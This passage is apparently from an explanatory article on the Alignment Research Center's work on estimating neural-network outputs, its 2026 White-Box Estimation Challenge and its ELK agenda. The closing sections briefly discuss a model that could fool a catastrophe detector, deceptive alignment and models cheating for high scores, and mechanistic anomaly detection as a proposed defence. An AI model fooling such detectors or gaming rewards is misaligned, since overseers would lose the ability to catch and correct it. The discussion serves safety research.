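2. At each table of weights, replace *μ* with *Wμ* and Σ with *W*Σ*W*ᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Where the network changes negative values to zero, treat each neuron's values as a bell curve, and calculate the new means, variances and covariances.
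4. Repeat for every layer and report the final means.

For example, a neuron with mean 0 and variance 1 has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34 after its negative values become zero. If two such neurons have a covariance of 0.1, their new covariance is approximately ½ × ½ × 0.1 = 0.025, because each neuron passes on a small change about half the time. The full formula would add less than 0.001. Covariances between different neurons are typically about 1/√*n* in a network *n* neurons wide, so this shortcut is more accurate in wider networks.

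The shortcut fails for a neuron's variance (its covariance with itself), giving 0.25 in this example instead of 0.34, however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances separately. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

The values leaving a layer don't follow a bell curve exactly, and third-order and higher cumulants measure how far they depart from one. If the method tracks cumulants up to order *K*, its squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ as the network's width *n* grows, but each extra order takes more computation. For networks of a fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their best version beats sampling by a factor of about *n* at high accuracy. The proof covers polynomial functions between the layers, and they expect it to extend to the function that sets negative values to zero.

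In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

They weaken with depth because each layer adds approximation errors to those it receives. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows no faster than (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, and their test results roughly fit this. At third order, doubling the depth would then multiply the squared error by about eight. Sampling runs the actual network, so it has no approximation errors to accumulate.

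The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron in the fourth hidden layer exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. For events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs, the error was under 30% of the true probability, while that many ordinary runs would almost certainly miss such an event. This is an improvement on ARC's 2024 experiments, where a method based on an independence assumption did worse than importance sampling. But those experiments used trained language models, which are much harder to analyze than networks with random weights.

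ARC has only begun to extend these methods to trained networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train an MLP 8 neurons wide to imitate a random MLP 16 neurons wide. This worked, but took slightly more computation than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's accuracy is guaranteed only for random weights. In 2025 ARC was also studying networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Training can produce weights that make the higher-order cumulants important, so a method that drops them can fail. ARC planned to rewrite such a network as a polynomial and use its coefficients as the explanation, but it had not yet found an efficient way to calculate the answer from them.

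### A contest with a score

On 28 May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of random networks it has not seen and estimates the average output of every neuron. The organizers compare the estimates with averages from a very large number of ordinary runs of the networks. Only the estimates for the last layer count towards the ranking.

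The score for each network, where lower is better, is

squared error × max(*f*, *C*/*B*),

where *C* is the computation the program used and *B* is the amount allowed. The floor, *f*, stops a very cheap but inaccurate program from winning. AIcrowd first set it at 0.5, and it was 0.1 by Phase 1. In skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, an entrant reports a squared error of 2.416 × 10⁻⁷ and a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, so the program used roughly 64% of its allowance. The score was 4.2 times better than that of ordinary sampling.

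The organizers changed the networks twice:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Depth divided by width | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Prize money | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In all three rounds, the allowance is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network, so the difficulty changed mainly with the networks' shape. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), Phase 1 made the networks four times deeper. ARC's algorithms were known to do badly on deep networks, so ARC expected plenty of room for improvement.

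The leading programs in the warm-up apparently used small learned networks to correct the estimates from third-order cumulant propagation. In Phase 1, however, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). It also reports that the organizers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation.

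Reducing *L*/*n* from 1/8 to 1/64 was a large concession to ARC's approach. If the conjectured error of (*L*/*n*)ᴷ is right, the change would cut a third-order method's error by a factor of 512. This makes sense for a contest meant to find ideas about reasoning from weights. But a win for such a method in Phase 2 would be weaker evidence for the principle than a win on the Phase 1 networks, where ARC had also expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling.

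### What the entrants tried

In *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), the entrant jamesrahenry surveyed the published Phase 1 methods with help from a language model. Several teams independently found that tracking only means and covariances stops working at 32 layers. One team measured a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling. Higher-order methods helped little. The gain from ARC's third-order method shrank from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, and the fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. One entrant found that multiplying the estimates by about 0.992 cut the error to roughly a third. This matched the accuracy of the third-order method with a five-hundredth of the computation, but nobody could derive the number mathematically.

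The more successful entrants kept sampling but chose the inputs carefully. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so an estimator can account for the length of the input exactly and sample only its direction. Two teams independently built the same evenly spread set of 66,048 directions to replace random ones. Another team used approximate means and variances to sort neurons into almost always off, almost always on, and uncertain, and did most of its sampling on the uncertain ones. Its squared error of 2.18 × 10⁻⁷ was the lowest published.

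Some entrants found ARC's method more useful when combined with sampling. They estimated the same quantity by both methods partway through the network, then used the difference to correct the sampled answer at the end. One correction cut the error by a factor of 2.39. These corrections work only if the estimate from the weights is accurate, so progress on ARC's method could still improve the hybrids.

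The top programs on the public leaderboard had errors of a few billionths, far lower than those of any published method, and their creators did not explain how they worked. The survey's author could not tell whether they used a new technique or partly matched the quirks of the organizers' reference answers. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, another entrant pointed to a program that used varying amounts of computation on the public networks but the same amount on every private one, which suggests that it treated the public networks specially. AIcrowd runs every Phase 1 entry on 50 public and 50 private networks, and planned to use new networks for the final Phase 2 ranking.

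ARC encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to find out how much progress the models could make on one of its own research problems when given a clear metric to improve. Many warm-up entries appear to have used them. One Phase 1 entrant wrote that AI systems had done most of the work, and regretted not being able to picture the ideas well enough to suggest something new.

ARC is less interested in high-scoring entries that nobody understands. It reserved $10,000 of the Phase 1 prizes and $20,000 of the Phase 2 prizes for the best algorithmic ideas, as judged by its own researchers. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC asks entrants to disclose how they used language models and to label any model-generated explanations they have not checked.

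AIcrowd set deadlines of 17 October 2026 for Phase 2 programs and 24 October for write-ups. According to one entrant, the winners are to be announced on 15 November. When Phase 2 opened, the organizers were still re-running the Phase 1 entries and had not announced the results. They had also provisionally planned a workshop for 11 and 12 December at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

### The two contests compared

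In 2022 ARC's researchers judged written proposals by hand, and admitted that their standards had been slightly inconsistent. In 2026 a computer ranks the entries, and the score alone determines $80,000 of the $100,000 in Phase 2. An entrant can submit a program, see its score and try again, up to 50 times a day in Phase 1 and 10 in Phase 2.

Automatic scoring lets people improve their score without improving the algorithm. ARC warned from the start that entrants could tamper with the software that counts operations. In Phase 1, programs could do some calculations outside this software, with a penalty for the time they took, but AIcrowd banned this in Phase 2. Leaders also have little incentive to publish, since explaining a method helps everyone else catch up. ARC can still learn from unpublished methods because the organizers have the code, but a program that a language model has tuned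 thousands of times may be hard to understand.

The larger difference is how much of ARC's problem each contest covered. An entry that fully met the 2022 standard would have solved ELK, whereas a perfect entry in 2026 would estimate the average output of an untrained network, and ARC would still have to work out how to apply the method to trained models. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes its previous prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". It does not name the ELK contest, but if the remark includes that contest, "pedagogical" must be the part that applies, because ELK was at the center of ARC's agenda in 2022. This fits the 2022 announcement, which offered to support people while they learned about the problem.

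### Doubts about random networks

Several readers of ARC's announcement on the forum LessWrong said they would rather work on trained networks, and one asked what supported ARC's bet that methods for random networks would carry over to trained ones. ARC pointed to examples where the matching sampling principle seems to hold, the lack of convincing counterexamples, and philosophical arguments. It also said that trained networks would create a practical problem in the contest, because entrants could use a lot of computation beforehand to fit a model that predicts the average output directly from the weights, and methods that analyze the network would struggle to compete.

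The main reply was that trained networks contain all the mess of random ones, with further structure on top. Researchers who study the inside of a network often explain part of a behavior but can't tell whether the messy remainder matters. If they had good methods for random networks, they could start from a network they understood and try to keep understanding it as training added structure. If no good methods exist even for random networks, ARC wants to find out soon and give up.

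This is a good reason to try random networks first, but it makes failure more informative than success. A random network has no knowledge to report or plan to hide, so even a perfect method for random networks would not address what made ELK difficult. One commenter also expected the errors in trained networks to have their own structure, rather than looking like random noise that a few extra statistics could describe.

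As a next step, ARC proposes separating a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. ARC's 2026 overview, written by one of its researchers, says that the organization does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. It says that good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

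Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, describes the program as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior by training, and he puts the chance of this below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the program fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

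### What remains of ELK

The work on averages does not fix the first weakness of ARC's training scheme, which is that a clever model could fool the catastrophe detector. This is the vault problem with the detector in place of the camera. ARC still plans to address it with mechanistic anomaly detection, now used during training. Developers would make the detector so robust that a model could fool it only on purpose. They would train the model to avoid both outputs that set off the detector and outputs that pass for an unusual reason.

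The 2026 overview, which its author presents as a personal view, lists five ingredients for aligning a powerful AI and marks only anomaly detection as optional. The author thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and the problem of models cheating to earn high scores, but describes it as "mostly on the back burner", and it still has no precise conjecture. The author cannot explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many colleagues remain optimistic.

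Two other parts of ARC's approach that matter for ELK are also at an early stage. ARC's estimators need a description of the inputs a model will receive, but some facts about those inputs, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, cannot be worked out from first principles. ARC would accept ordinary sampling for these facts, because no training process has shaped them to mislead. ARC also needs a definition of good behavior that distinguishes making the world good from making the user think it is good. The overview describes this as the most neglected part of the agenda.

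Christiano still expects explanations to help developers reward a model for producing good results for the right reasons, as he proposed in 2022. He says ARC has not developed the idea much recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck.
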